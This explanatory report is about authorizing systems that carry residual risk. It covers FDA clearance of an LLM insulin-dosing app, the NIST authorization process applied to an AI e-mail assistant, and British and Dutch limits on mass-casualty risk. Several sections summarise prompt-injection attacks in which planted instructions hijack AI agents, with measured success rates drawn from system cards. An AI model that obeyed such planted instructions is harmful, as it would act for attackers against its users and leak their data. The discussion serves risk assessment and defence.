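To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology can differ, but the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. In a 510(k) review, the FDA therefore usually compares the new device with one it already allows, rather than judging whether the residual risk is acceptable in itself. An AI developer may make a similar comparison by arguing that its model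 adds little to the danger from rivals' models. A successful De Novo request creates a new type of device, which later makers can use as a predicate.

The FDA makes a benefit-risk determination for De Novo requests and premarket approvals. Reviewers consider the size, likelihood and duration of both the benefits and the harms. They also consider what other treatments exist, what risks patients are willing to take and how uncertain the estimates are. The FDA will tolerate more uncertainty about a device for a deadly disease with no treatment than about one for a condition that existing products handle well.

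The agency can also approve a high-risk device on condition that the maker runs a further study after sales begin. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA guidance on benefit-risk determinations already allows authorisation while some questions about effectiveness remain open, if data from use can answer them. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, adds that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do this.

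Software poses a further difficulty because its maker keeps changing it. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA was using such plans as early as 2020, before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

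### UpDoc and the wrong dose

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission. On 25 June 2026, the company announced the clearance of what it called the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* links that announcement to the December clearance.

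The FDA's public records on UpDoc do not mention a language model. They describe a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, that patients can speak or chat with. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, in an article published after August 2026, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorised a generative AI device. The company and the government therefore seem to disagree about what UpDoc is. Perhaps the FDA sees the conversation as just another way to enter data, or perhaps the version it reviewed differed from the one the company launched. The public records don't explain the discrepancy, but they specify what the conversational part of the product may decide, whatever software it runs on.

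The clearance letter and summary from the FDA (2025) divide the work as follows.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Type of insulin, starting dose, maximum dose and blood sugar target | The prescribing clinician |
| The next dose | A calculation that follows the clinician's rules, with changes limited to 20% up or down by default |
| What to do about a symptom that the clinician's plan covers | The plan, which may change the dose or lock the system |
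| What to do about any other symptom | The system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |
| What the patient has reported | The patient's own entry, a connected glucose meter, or the conversational agent |

The last row contains most of what a language model could get wrong. UpDoc does not diagnose or interpret symptoms. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires every change under the company's change control plan to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, argues that the main danger is now that the model might fail to extract the right facts from the conversation and pass them on, not that it might invent a dose.

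Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin and reports a fasting blood sugar of 115, within the usual target range of 80 to 130, but the agent mishears and records 150. Because 150 is above the target, the calculation may raise the dose, but the default limit caps it at 24 units. A single misheard reading may have a smaller effect, because the FDA's decision summary indicates that the calculation can use an average of several readings.

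Repeated errors would do more harm. Three maximum increases would take the dose from 20 units to 24, then 28.8, then 34.6, a rise of 73%. This could happen in little more than a week, because the clinician can allow an increase as often as every three days. The clinician's maximum dose would still apply, and a patient's report of feeling shaky would trigger either the plan's response or a lock.

The worst remaining case is probably that the agent misses a symptom. If the patient mentions shakiness in passing and the agent doesn't record it, the lock never activates. The fixed calculation can then raise the dose as its rules specify, even though the increase is wrong for the patient.

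On paper, the FDA accepted this residual risk because UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients use with a keypad. It published no error rate for the conversations and no separate weighing of benefits against risks. The company performed no clinical testing for the submission. It tested the software and its cybersecurity, and it had representative patients and clinicians carry out the critical tasks. (An earlier Stanford trial had studied a voice-based assistant for insulin, but the clearance summary doesn't rely on it.)

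UpDoc's design made a comparison with d-Nav plausible. A mistake by the conversational agent can only reach the patient through a calculation that a clinician has set up and that has limits on each step and on the total. Innolitics thinks this narrowness is probably why UpDoc qualified for 510(k) clearance and avoided the De Novo route. It would be much harder to find a predicate for an assistant that chose treatments freely.

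UpDoc's change control plan covers five kinds of change: default settings, newly approved insulins, further dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, the look of the app, and new ways of entering data. The updated software must pass 100% of its tests, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. Exact matching is a sensible requirement for a connected glucose meter, but a language model that processes speech could pass every test on a finite set of recordings and still make an error with the next patient.

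### Objections to clearance by equivalence

According to published counts, roughly 97% of the devices on the FDA's list of AI devices were cleared through the 510(k) route. If that share still holds for the more than 1,500 devices authorised so far, the makers of about 1,450 had to show equivalence with an older product, and only a few dozen devices had to be justified on their own merits.

Small differences between each device and its predicate can add up, so that the last device in a chain differs a great deal from the first. UpDoc shows some of this drift. Its legal category is "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a type of device originally meant for lung measurements. It can raise doses every three days, while D-Nav did so at most once a week, and its patients can say their readings aloud instead of typing them as D-Nav's did. All of these differences may well be safe, but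 the argument for the newest device still depends on how good the older ones were. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the 510(k) process for moderate-risk devices because it was not designed to establish that a device is safe and effective.

The public also sees little of the evidence. In a September 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lin and colleagues examined the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared up to 2023. They found that 47% did not report the design of the study behind the device, 53% did not report the amount of training data, and 96% gave no demographic information about the patients. Fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. Doctors could seldom tell from these summaries whether a device's benefits outweighed its risks.

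Defenders of the present system can fairly reply that the study examined only summaries, while FDA reviewers see much more. For UpDoc they received design specifications, test protocols, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents, none of which appear in the summary. An item missing from a summary may therefore have been in the file. That answers the charge that the FDA cleared devices without evidence, but outsiders, like readers of the AI developers' policies, still have to trust a judgment they can't check.

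The evidence a regulator requires should also be proportionate to the device's risk. A dose calculator that follows a doctor's instructions is less dangerous than a heart valve, and requiring a clinical trial for every such product would delay all of them. Meanwhile, patients would use a paper instruction sheet or ask a general chatbot that no regulator has reviewed. After a cleared device is sold, its maker must still run a quality system, report injuries and malfunctions, and correct faults. Lin and colleagues found adverse event reports for only about 5% of the devices, and most of the reports were of malfunctions. The true share of devices with adverse events is probably higher, because a doctor may not notice that software contributed to an injury.

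Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the medical technology lobby group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers before and after a device is sold are sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the regulatory routes need updating. The UpDoc case gives AdvaMed's position some support, since the existing process worked for a product that used conversation to supply inputs to a fixed calculation. It gives less support for relying on that process when a device writes its own advice, because there may be no older device to compare it with.

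### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the FDA's web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence in future submissions. The agency hasn't decided whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses. Policy could be years away. Covington points out that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance came years later.

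The paper places each device function on two axes: how independently the software acts, and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis.

| Position | An insulin product at that position |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Shows the patient's chance of low blood sugar this week |
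| Informational, action-directing | Tells the patient to take 24 units tonight |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Prepares a new prescription, which a nurse approves |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Changes the setting on the patient's insulin pump |

The second axis can matter more than the first. The FDA compares software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The stroke software is riskier even if professionals supervise both equally closely.

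Lenz likens the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is helpful as long as readers don't mistake independence for an error rate. A model that prepares prescriptions for a nurse may be wrong as often as one that controls a pump, but fewer of its errors lead to harm because the nurse catches some of them.

The FDA also raises complications that a simple grid would miss. Patients may be less able than doctors to spot a bad answer. A conversation can begin with general information and become more directive with each turn. A tool that decides whether someone needs urgent care can do harm by sending too few or too many people to hospital, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an instruction less directive,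 and ISO 14971 puts warnings last for the same reason.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to reviewing devices before sale, modelled on how doctors qualify. The first stage, benchmarking, would test clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safety behaviour, as board exams do for doctors. The second, clinical confirmation, would be closer to supervised practice. For some devices, the maker could run the product on past cases. For others, it could use "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside a live clinic without influencing care. The riskiest devices might need a randomised trial. In each case the maker would test the finished product, and a good score for the underlying language model would not be enough.

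A test like this needs a pass mark. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA suggests basing the comparison on how people will use the device. The comparison might involve a clinician and the software working together for some devices, and the software alone for others. Software that advises on insulin doses might then pass despite a known rate of wrong doses if it made fewer errors than an average clinician. Lenz objects that the paper doesn't help makers write the design requirements that should determine their pass marks, and that it should address those requirements before discussing how to test.

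The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency describes three kinds of monitoring. Makers could periodically repeat the benchmarks against thresholds set in advance, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for signs that performance is getting worse. Monitoring is needed because a company that builds its product on another developer's model may find that the model has changed.

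Monitoring after release can make up for limited testing beforehand only if it is strong enough to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Suppose tests before release leave the rate of dangerous doses somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In the first 100,000 recommendations, patients would receive between 10 and 100 dangerous doses. Clinicians who reviewed one recommendation in 50 would see 2,000 of them. They could expect to find two dangerous doses at the higher rate and usually none at the lower, but they might easily find none even at the higher rate. The review might therefore fail to show whether the rate was high or low, and patients would meanwhile be exposed to a risk that the maker had not resolved before release.

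The FDA has begun trying a version of this trade. Its TEMPO pilot exempts companies from the usual requirements for authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

### What the comments said

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. It drew more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

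The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide what evidence and safeguards a product needs, but opposes making them a new classification system that would automatically assign a device to a particular route. The Chamber also warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage makers to design around them instead of reducing risk. For example, a company might reword "take 24 units" as "many patients in your position take 24 units" to escape a stricter category. The Chamber accepts the FDA's point about disclaimers, but asks for clear criteria and worked examples so that two reviewers would place the same product in the same box.

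The Chamber also wants the FDA to drop the word "competency", because software can pass a set of tests without having a doctor's general competence. It prefers tests of the specific tasks in a product's intended use. This seems right for a narrow product like UpDoc. But for an open-ended assistant the list of tasks would be very long, and the FDA turned to the comparison with doctors partly because it could not test every input and output.

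Others are more concerned with what happens after a device is sold. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. In response to an earlier FDA request, AdvaMed opposed duplicative or prescriptive monitoring requirements for all AI devices and asked the FDA to rely on the quality system rules that makers already follow, MedTech Dive reported. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk.

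Hospitals and doctors also want to know who will be responsible for a device's errors. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reported that groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the groups consider those companies best equipped to evaluate the tools. Owens agrees that vendors should keep their products working well, but says that in her experience they don't always do so, and she expects hospitals to vet the tools too. FDA clearance allows a company to sell its product, but each hospital still has to decide whether to use it, and someone there has to be responsible for that decision.

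## How security officers authorize systems with known weaknesses

A hospital that buys a cleared device connects it to a network full of other software, much of which has flaws the hospital's staff already know about. Security officers regard this as normal because they assume every system has weaknesses, including some nobody has found. An organization that waited for a flawless system would never run one. Officers therefore ask whether this organization should run this system, in this setting, until a stated date, which is a narrower question than whether the system is safe.

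The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to authorize a system with known weaknesses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, describes it in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as Special Publication 800-37. Federal agencies must follow the procedure for most of their systems, and companies may use it voluntarily.

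### From category to decision

Suppose a government pensions agency with 10,000 employees wants to run the e-mail assistant. Its staff would go through seven steps.

1. Prepare: the agency decides who is responsible for what, and how much risk it is willing to bear overall.
2. Categorize: staff rate how much harm would follow if the system's data leaked, if someone altered it, or if the system stopped working. The assistant reads letters containing pensioners' bank details, so a leak would be serious.
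3. Select: staff choose safeguards, which NIST calls controls. A higher category calls for more of them.
4. Implement: staff put the controls in place and record how they did it.
5. Assess: an assessor tests whether the controls work. The system's owner can attach a rebuttal to the findings but can't change them.
6. Authorize: a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Monitor: staff keep checking the controls and watch for changes in the system and its surroundings.

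The authorizing official receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessor's reports, a repair plan and an executive summary. A representative may help analyse the risk, but only the official can accept it. At CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, the chief information officer is the authorizing official. The official must consult whoever oversees risk for the whole agency, because systems depend on one another. For example, a hijacked e-mail assistant is more dangerous if the payments office treats any message from a colleague's account as genuine.

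The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-37 NISTSP37-6*, a guide from a compliance vendor, lists under the authorization step five responses to risk that are common in security work.

| Response | What the pensions agency might do about planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Accept | Tolerate a small number of hijacked e-mails |
| Avoid | Keep the assistant away from mail that comes from outside |
| Mitigate | Require an employee to approve each message before it goes out |
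| Share | Agree with the supplier to split any losses |
| Transfer | Buy insurance against fraud |

Sharing and transferring mostly move the financial loss. A pensioner whose bank details have leaked gains little from the agency's insurance policy.

The official can then authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or deny authorization. NIST's examples of conditions include keeping the number of users to a minimum, restricting the hours of use, increasing logging and switching off some functions. The official can also authorize a system only for the duration of a live test. The official denies authorization when the risk is unacceptable and the agency can't take immediate steps to reduce it. If the system is already running, it must stop. The official then works with the system's owner to revise the repair plan, so a denial need not be permanent.

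### Repair plans and substitute controls

The repair plan, which NIST calls a plan of action and milestones, allows an official to approve a system that has failed part of its assessment. For each flaw the agency intends to fix, the plan lists the tasks, the money and people they need, and the completion dates. It also recommends whether to do each task before or after authorization. If the assistant's logs leave out deleted drafts, for example, the official might let it start in January provided the team fixes the logs by the end of March.

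When an agency can't use a required control, it can substitute a compensating control, which is a different safeguard that gives comparable protection. Language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so the pensions agency might compensate by having ordinary code block any message that contains a bank account number. That would protect the bank details, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked assistant from sending a resignation letter.

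Prompt injection is hard to handle in a repair plan because nobody can honestly give a date for fixing the underlying flaw. The team can only promise measures such as adding an approval screen by 1 March or running new attacks against the assistant every quarter. The official therefore has to accept the residual risk, and NIST does not require a repair plan entry for a flaw the official has accepted. The flaw stays in the assessment report and staff must watch for changes in the risk, but there is no longer a deadline for fixing it. So the weaknesses most likely to be permanent can disappear from the repair plan, and the expiry date on the authorization is one of the few things that will force the agency to look at them again.

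### Expiry and revocation

The official sets the expiry date and can bring it forward at any time if concern grows. NIST also allows the official to rescind an authorization if the system's owner breaks its conditions or breaches the agency's policies, for example by failing to maintain effective monitoring. If the official authorized the assistant on condition that staff review its logs, and they stop doing so, the official could rescind the authorization even if no attack has succeeded.

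With a fixed expiry date, the official who authorizes a system may learn nothing more about it until the authorization expires. Older NIST text, reproduced by the security company Tenable, refers to a three-year reauthorization requirement and lets agencies meet it through continuous monitoring. The White House budget office told NIST to publish guidance on moving from periodic reauthorization to continuous monitoring, and *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*, by Dempsey, Ross and Stine, explained how agencies could do this.

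Under ongoing authorization, the official reviews fresh monitoring data on a set schedule, and the authorization need not have an end date. Events such as news of a threat, a rise in the number of faults found, or a significant change to the system also trigger an immediate review. A new version of the language model would very probably count as a significant change, since NIST's examples include installing an upgraded application. But the agency first has to find out about the new version, and NIST warns that changes made by outside suppliers can be hard to detect.

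### When renewal becomes routine

Suppose the pensions agency's official accepts the assistant's remaining risk for one year. The estimate on file is 50 harmful messages a year. It comes from the earlier example, in which the assistant obeyed 500 of 50,000 planted messages and employees caught nine in ten of the bad requests.

Over the next two years, the attackers double the number of messages they plant. Employees, who have by now approved thousands of harmless e-mails, catch only seven in ten of the bad ones. The assistant obeys 1,000 planted messages a year, and 300 get through. The model hasn't changed, so whoever fills in the renewal form can truthfully write that the flaw is the same, but the official who signs it accepts six times the risk that the first signature covered.

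Refusing has also become more disruptive. A refusal at the start would only have delayed a launch, but a refusal at the second renewal would take a tool away from 10,000 people who have arranged their work around it. A hijacked e-mail also looks much like any other e-mail from the same employee, so an agency that misses most of its hijackings will have no reported incidents either. The official may still find the lack of reports reassuring.

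NIST's rules counter some of this. A new authorizing official must review the file and explicitly accept the risk, and can set new conditions. For systems of moderate or high impact, the people who produce and analyse the monitoring data must meet the agency's standard of independence. The agency can also define thresholds that trigger a review.

Thresholds are probably the most useful of these for a permanent flaw, because they let the official tie the acceptance to the assumptions behind it. When first signing, the official could accept the risk on the condition that there are no more than 75 harmful messages a year, employees catch at least 85% of bad requests, and the assistant has no access to payment systems. The agency could measure the catch rate by planting harmless test messages. In the example, a drop to 70% would then reopen the decision before the renewal date.

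Ongoing authorization helps only if the monitoring detects the failure that matters. NIST considers it impractical to switch to ongoing authorization while much of the monitoring is still manual, and the most important figure for the assistant, the number of successful hijackings, is difficult to collect automatically. NIST also lets each agency decide how formally the official must confirm that they still accept the risk, so a monthly click on a dashboard could become as routine as a signature every three years.

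### What officials and developers say about prompt injection

In his National Cyber Security Centre post of 8 December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, so the people who authorize systems should expect a residual risk that no product or appliance can remove. If a system's security can't tolerate that risk, he wrote, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). In NIST's terms, the official should deny authorization.

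He described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an attacker who lacks those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argued that a language model will always be open to confusion. An organization should therefore assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can use. He advised buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to watch for failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

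He worried that the history of SQL injection would repeat itself with language models. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after programmers had built databases into a large share of websites without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and this time there may be no equivalent fix.

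Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its Atlas browser, saying that the nature of prompt injection made deterministic guarantees "challenging". It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which persist despite years of efforts to stop them. OpenAI aims to respond quickly when its automated attacker finds a new kind of attack. It trains the agent against the attack and sends the improved version to all users, ideally before criminals discover the same method.

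The comparison with scams is a fair argument for tolerating some failures, since every company employs people who occasionally fall for a fraudulent e-mail. It is less reassuring about scale. A message that fools one employee may not fool the next, but a message that hijacks one copy of an agent will often hijack other copies of it until the developer responds. (The repair also reaches every copy, which is an advantage over training employees.)

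Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which makes a browser that competes with OpenAI's, had published research warning that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

By the summer of 2026, some observers were more optimistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on a browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had failed in all 129 test scenarios. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave the usual reply that people will always find and exploit new vulnerabilities.

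### How often the attacks work

The best published figures come from Anthropic's system cards, which report the company's tests of its new models. VentureBeat covered the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and The Decoder covered the one for Opus 5.

| Model and date of its card | What the testers attacked | How often the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0%, without extra safeguards |
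| Opus 4.6 | An agent operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | The same agent, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | A browser agent, per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | A browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
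| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6's failure rate varied widely depending on the product around it, so an official who is considering a coding assistant learns little from the result for an agent that operates a whole computer.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. The testers' success rate was still below 86% after 200 attempts, probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others resist almost every attempt. An official should therefore ask for the measured rate after many attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

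The safeguards around Opus 4.8 reduced the success rate of attacks on the browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. A company that builds its own agent on the model without those safeguards may get a rate closer to 31.5%. Even at 0.5%, an agent would obey 250 of the pensions agency's 50,000 messages if the senders were as skilled as the testers, though most criminals presumably are not.

Opus 5's score of zero is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Opus 4.8 had already scored zero across 129 environments with the safeguards on and extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, turned off. Opus 5 also failed 2.0% of the time in the test by Gray Swan, a security firm. And if 1% of situations were exploitable, a random set of 129 would include none of them about 27% of the time. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date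 on an external benchmark of planted instructions.

Comparing developers is harder. According to VentureBeat, the April system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, which reported how well the model resisted known attacks arriving through connectors, the links between the model and other services. The resulting score is much less useful for judging how the model would handle attackers who adapt, which is the kind OpenAI expects.

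### Opposite verdicts on the same flaw

In December 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*, a repost of a PC Mag article, quotes Gartner's view that these browsers are "too risky for general adoption by most organizations". OpenAI had released its AI browser, Atlas, two months earlier and kept it available with restrictions and advice. The company recommended that users stay logged out, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as asking the agent to review their e-mail and do whatever is needed.

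Gartner and OpenAI disagreed less about the technology than these verdicts suggest. Gartner's title contains the words "for now", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reported that the block should last until companies can adequately manage the risks. Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future* describes how a company could come to approve a browser. The company assesses the security of the AI service behind it, decides whether the risk is acceptable in its own circumstances, and teaches employees what the browser may send to that service. Gartner's position is close to a NIST denial that comes with a revised plan.

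The difference is mainly that OpenAI was offering a product to people with many different uses for it, while Gartner was advising companies whose employees spend the day logged in to confidential systems.

Two hypothetical firms use the same browser agent, which saves each of them $50,000 of work a year. Each faces 200 hijacking attempts a year, and 0.5% of them, or one, succeeds. A market research agency uses the agent logged out, to read public web pages, and a hijacking costs it $100 in wasted time. A payroll company uses it in a browser logged in to clients' bank accounts, where one false transfer costs $400,000. The market research agency should authorize the agent and the payroll company should not, although the model and its failure rate are the same. The payroll company could require logged-out use, but it would then lose most of the $50,000, because most of its work is in those accounts.

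The decision also depends on how well the organization can control the browser. The AI sidebar can send the page on screen, the browsing history and the open tabs to a cloud service unless someone tightens the settings and manages them centrally. A bank with a security team can manage those settings and investigate odd behaviour the same day. A ten-person charity may have nobody to do either, so the same authorization conditions would protect it less.

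Security officers also have to consider whether employees would obey a ban. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) accepts that caution makes sense but calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Suppose 1,000 employees want an AI browser and 300 would ignore a ban, using it with the default settings and no logging. If the company instead approved it for all 1,000 with restrictions, the restrictions would have to prevent more than 70% of hijackings for the total to be lower than under the ban. The safeguards that Anthropic tested on Opus 4.8 would easily exceed that threshold. A ban may still work well at a company that can technically block installation, as Gartner recommends for services that fail the assessment, because far fewer than 300 employees could get around it.

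These calculations include only the organization's own gains and losses. An authorizing official also has to consider that the payroll company's clients could lose money without having agreed to the risk.

Better prompt injection scores alone would not reverse Gartner's advice either. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the firm was also concerned about agents that reason badly and make expensive purchases by mistake, browsers that give away passwords on fraudulent sites, and employees who have the browser complete their security training. If the payroll company's contracts forbid sending client data to an outside cloud service, the company would have to block the sidebar even if prompt injection never worked.

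## How severity, scale and reversibility separate blocking risks from tolerable ones

The payroll company's decision came down to multiplying a few figures. The same calculation works for most residual failures:

**expected yearly loss = uses per year × share of uses that meet the trigger × chance of failure × chance that nobody catches it × harm per failure**

The trigger is whatever sets off the failure. For the e-mail assistant it is a planted instruction, and for the medical assistant it might be an unusual combination of drugs.

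Here is the calculation for the e-mail assistant across all its customers, with invented figures:

| Step | Invented figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million tasks a day | 3.65 billion tasks a year |
| Trigger | One attack per 100,000 tasks | 36,500 attacks |
| Failure | 1% of attacks succeed | 365 hijackings |
| Not caught | Filters and employees catch 90% | 36.5 uncaught failures |
| Harm | $5,000 per failure | $182,500 a year |

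That is about five thousandths of a cent per task. The developer could refund every victim and barely notice.

Because the factors multiply, an error in any of them changes the estimated loss by the same proportion. If attackers find a better technique and 10% of attacks succeed, the loss rises to $1.8 million. If filters and employees catch 80% instead of 90%, the loss doubles because they miss twice as many. Narrower permissions reduce the harm per failure, and a quick response limits how many failures one attack can cause. The chance of failure has to come from tests, which are least informative when failures are rare.

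Suppose that releasing a biology model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people. The formula gives an average of 100 deaths a year, even though no one would die from such an event in 9,999 years out of 10,000.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose the medical assistant answers a billion questions a year, and one answer in ten million kills a patient. That also averages 100 deaths a year, but they occur steadily. In most years the total would fall between 80 and 120.

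The medical assistant's maker can learn from those deaths. Doctors report some of them, and engineers may notice that many involve the same drug and add a dose limit, which might bring next year's total down to 60. The biology model's developer has no such record to learn from. Even if the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100 a year, 30 years would pass without one about 74% of the time, so a clean history would barely help the developer tell whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Clear evidence would come only from the catastrophe itself, which could not be undone.

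Compensation fails too. The e-mail assistant's victims can get their $5,000 back. A patient's family can at least sue a company that still exists. If a developer owed £1.65 million for each of a million deaths, the bill would be £1.65 trillion. (Britain's safety regulator used £1.65 million in 2008 as the value of preventing one death.)

The formula also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues point out in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that one storm can flood many areas at once. In 1953 the sea broke through Dutch defences in about 140 places, across roughly ten of today's protected areas. AI products have a similar weakness because all their customers may rely on the same model. An average of 36.5 uncaught hijackings a year could mean about three a month, or none for nine years and then 365 in the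 tenth, when somebody finds an attack that works everywhere. A developer that has budgeted $182,500 a year for refunds would find the second pattern much harder to cover.

To quantify this difference, we can use a formula that a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed, described in TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards*. The formula adds three standard deviations to the average number of deaths, where the standard deviation measures how far yearly totals typically stray from the average. The medical assistant's standard deviation is about 10 deaths, so its score is 100 + 30 = 130. The biology model's is about 10,000, so its score is 100 + 30,000 = 30,100, which is over 200 times worse despite the identical average. The multiplier of three is a judgment about how much people dislike disasters, and someone who dislikes them less could use a multiplier of one.

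### British and Dutch limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators of chemical plants have had to deal with rare disasters for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. People put up with a tolerable risk because they want the benefits, and the operator must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action.

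For a member of the public, HSE's tolerable region runs from a 1 in a million to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. But a limit on each person's risk does not prevent disasters. Two plants could each expose 100,000 neighbours to the same 1 in a million yearly chance of death, even if one kills a single neighbour every ten years on average and the other kills all 100,000 at once, on average once in a million years.

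HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many deaths. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

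HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors that the regulator has since withdrawn, extended the limit to accidents of other sizes. It assumed that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be one tenth as frequent. The yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people should therefore be at most 0.01/N.

The Dutch line is steeper. The yearly chance should be at most 0.001/N², so ten times as many deaths require a frequency a hundred times lower. *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland, 2023), an environmental permit rule from the executive of the province of South Holland, gives the points for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. The last row of this table extends both lines far beyond the accidents they were meant for.

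| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

For a million deaths, the Dutch formula gives 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000² = 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one event in about 70,000 times the age of the universe. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the hypothetical biology model's risk would be 10,000 times the British limit and 100 billion times the Dutch one.

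A British limit of this shape treats a thousand deaths in one explosion as equal to a thousand deaths in separate car crashes, while the Dutch limit treats the explosion as much worse. HSE has not been entirely consistent on this. In its withdrawn guidance, it noted that research had questioned building an aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that decisions about the cost of safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

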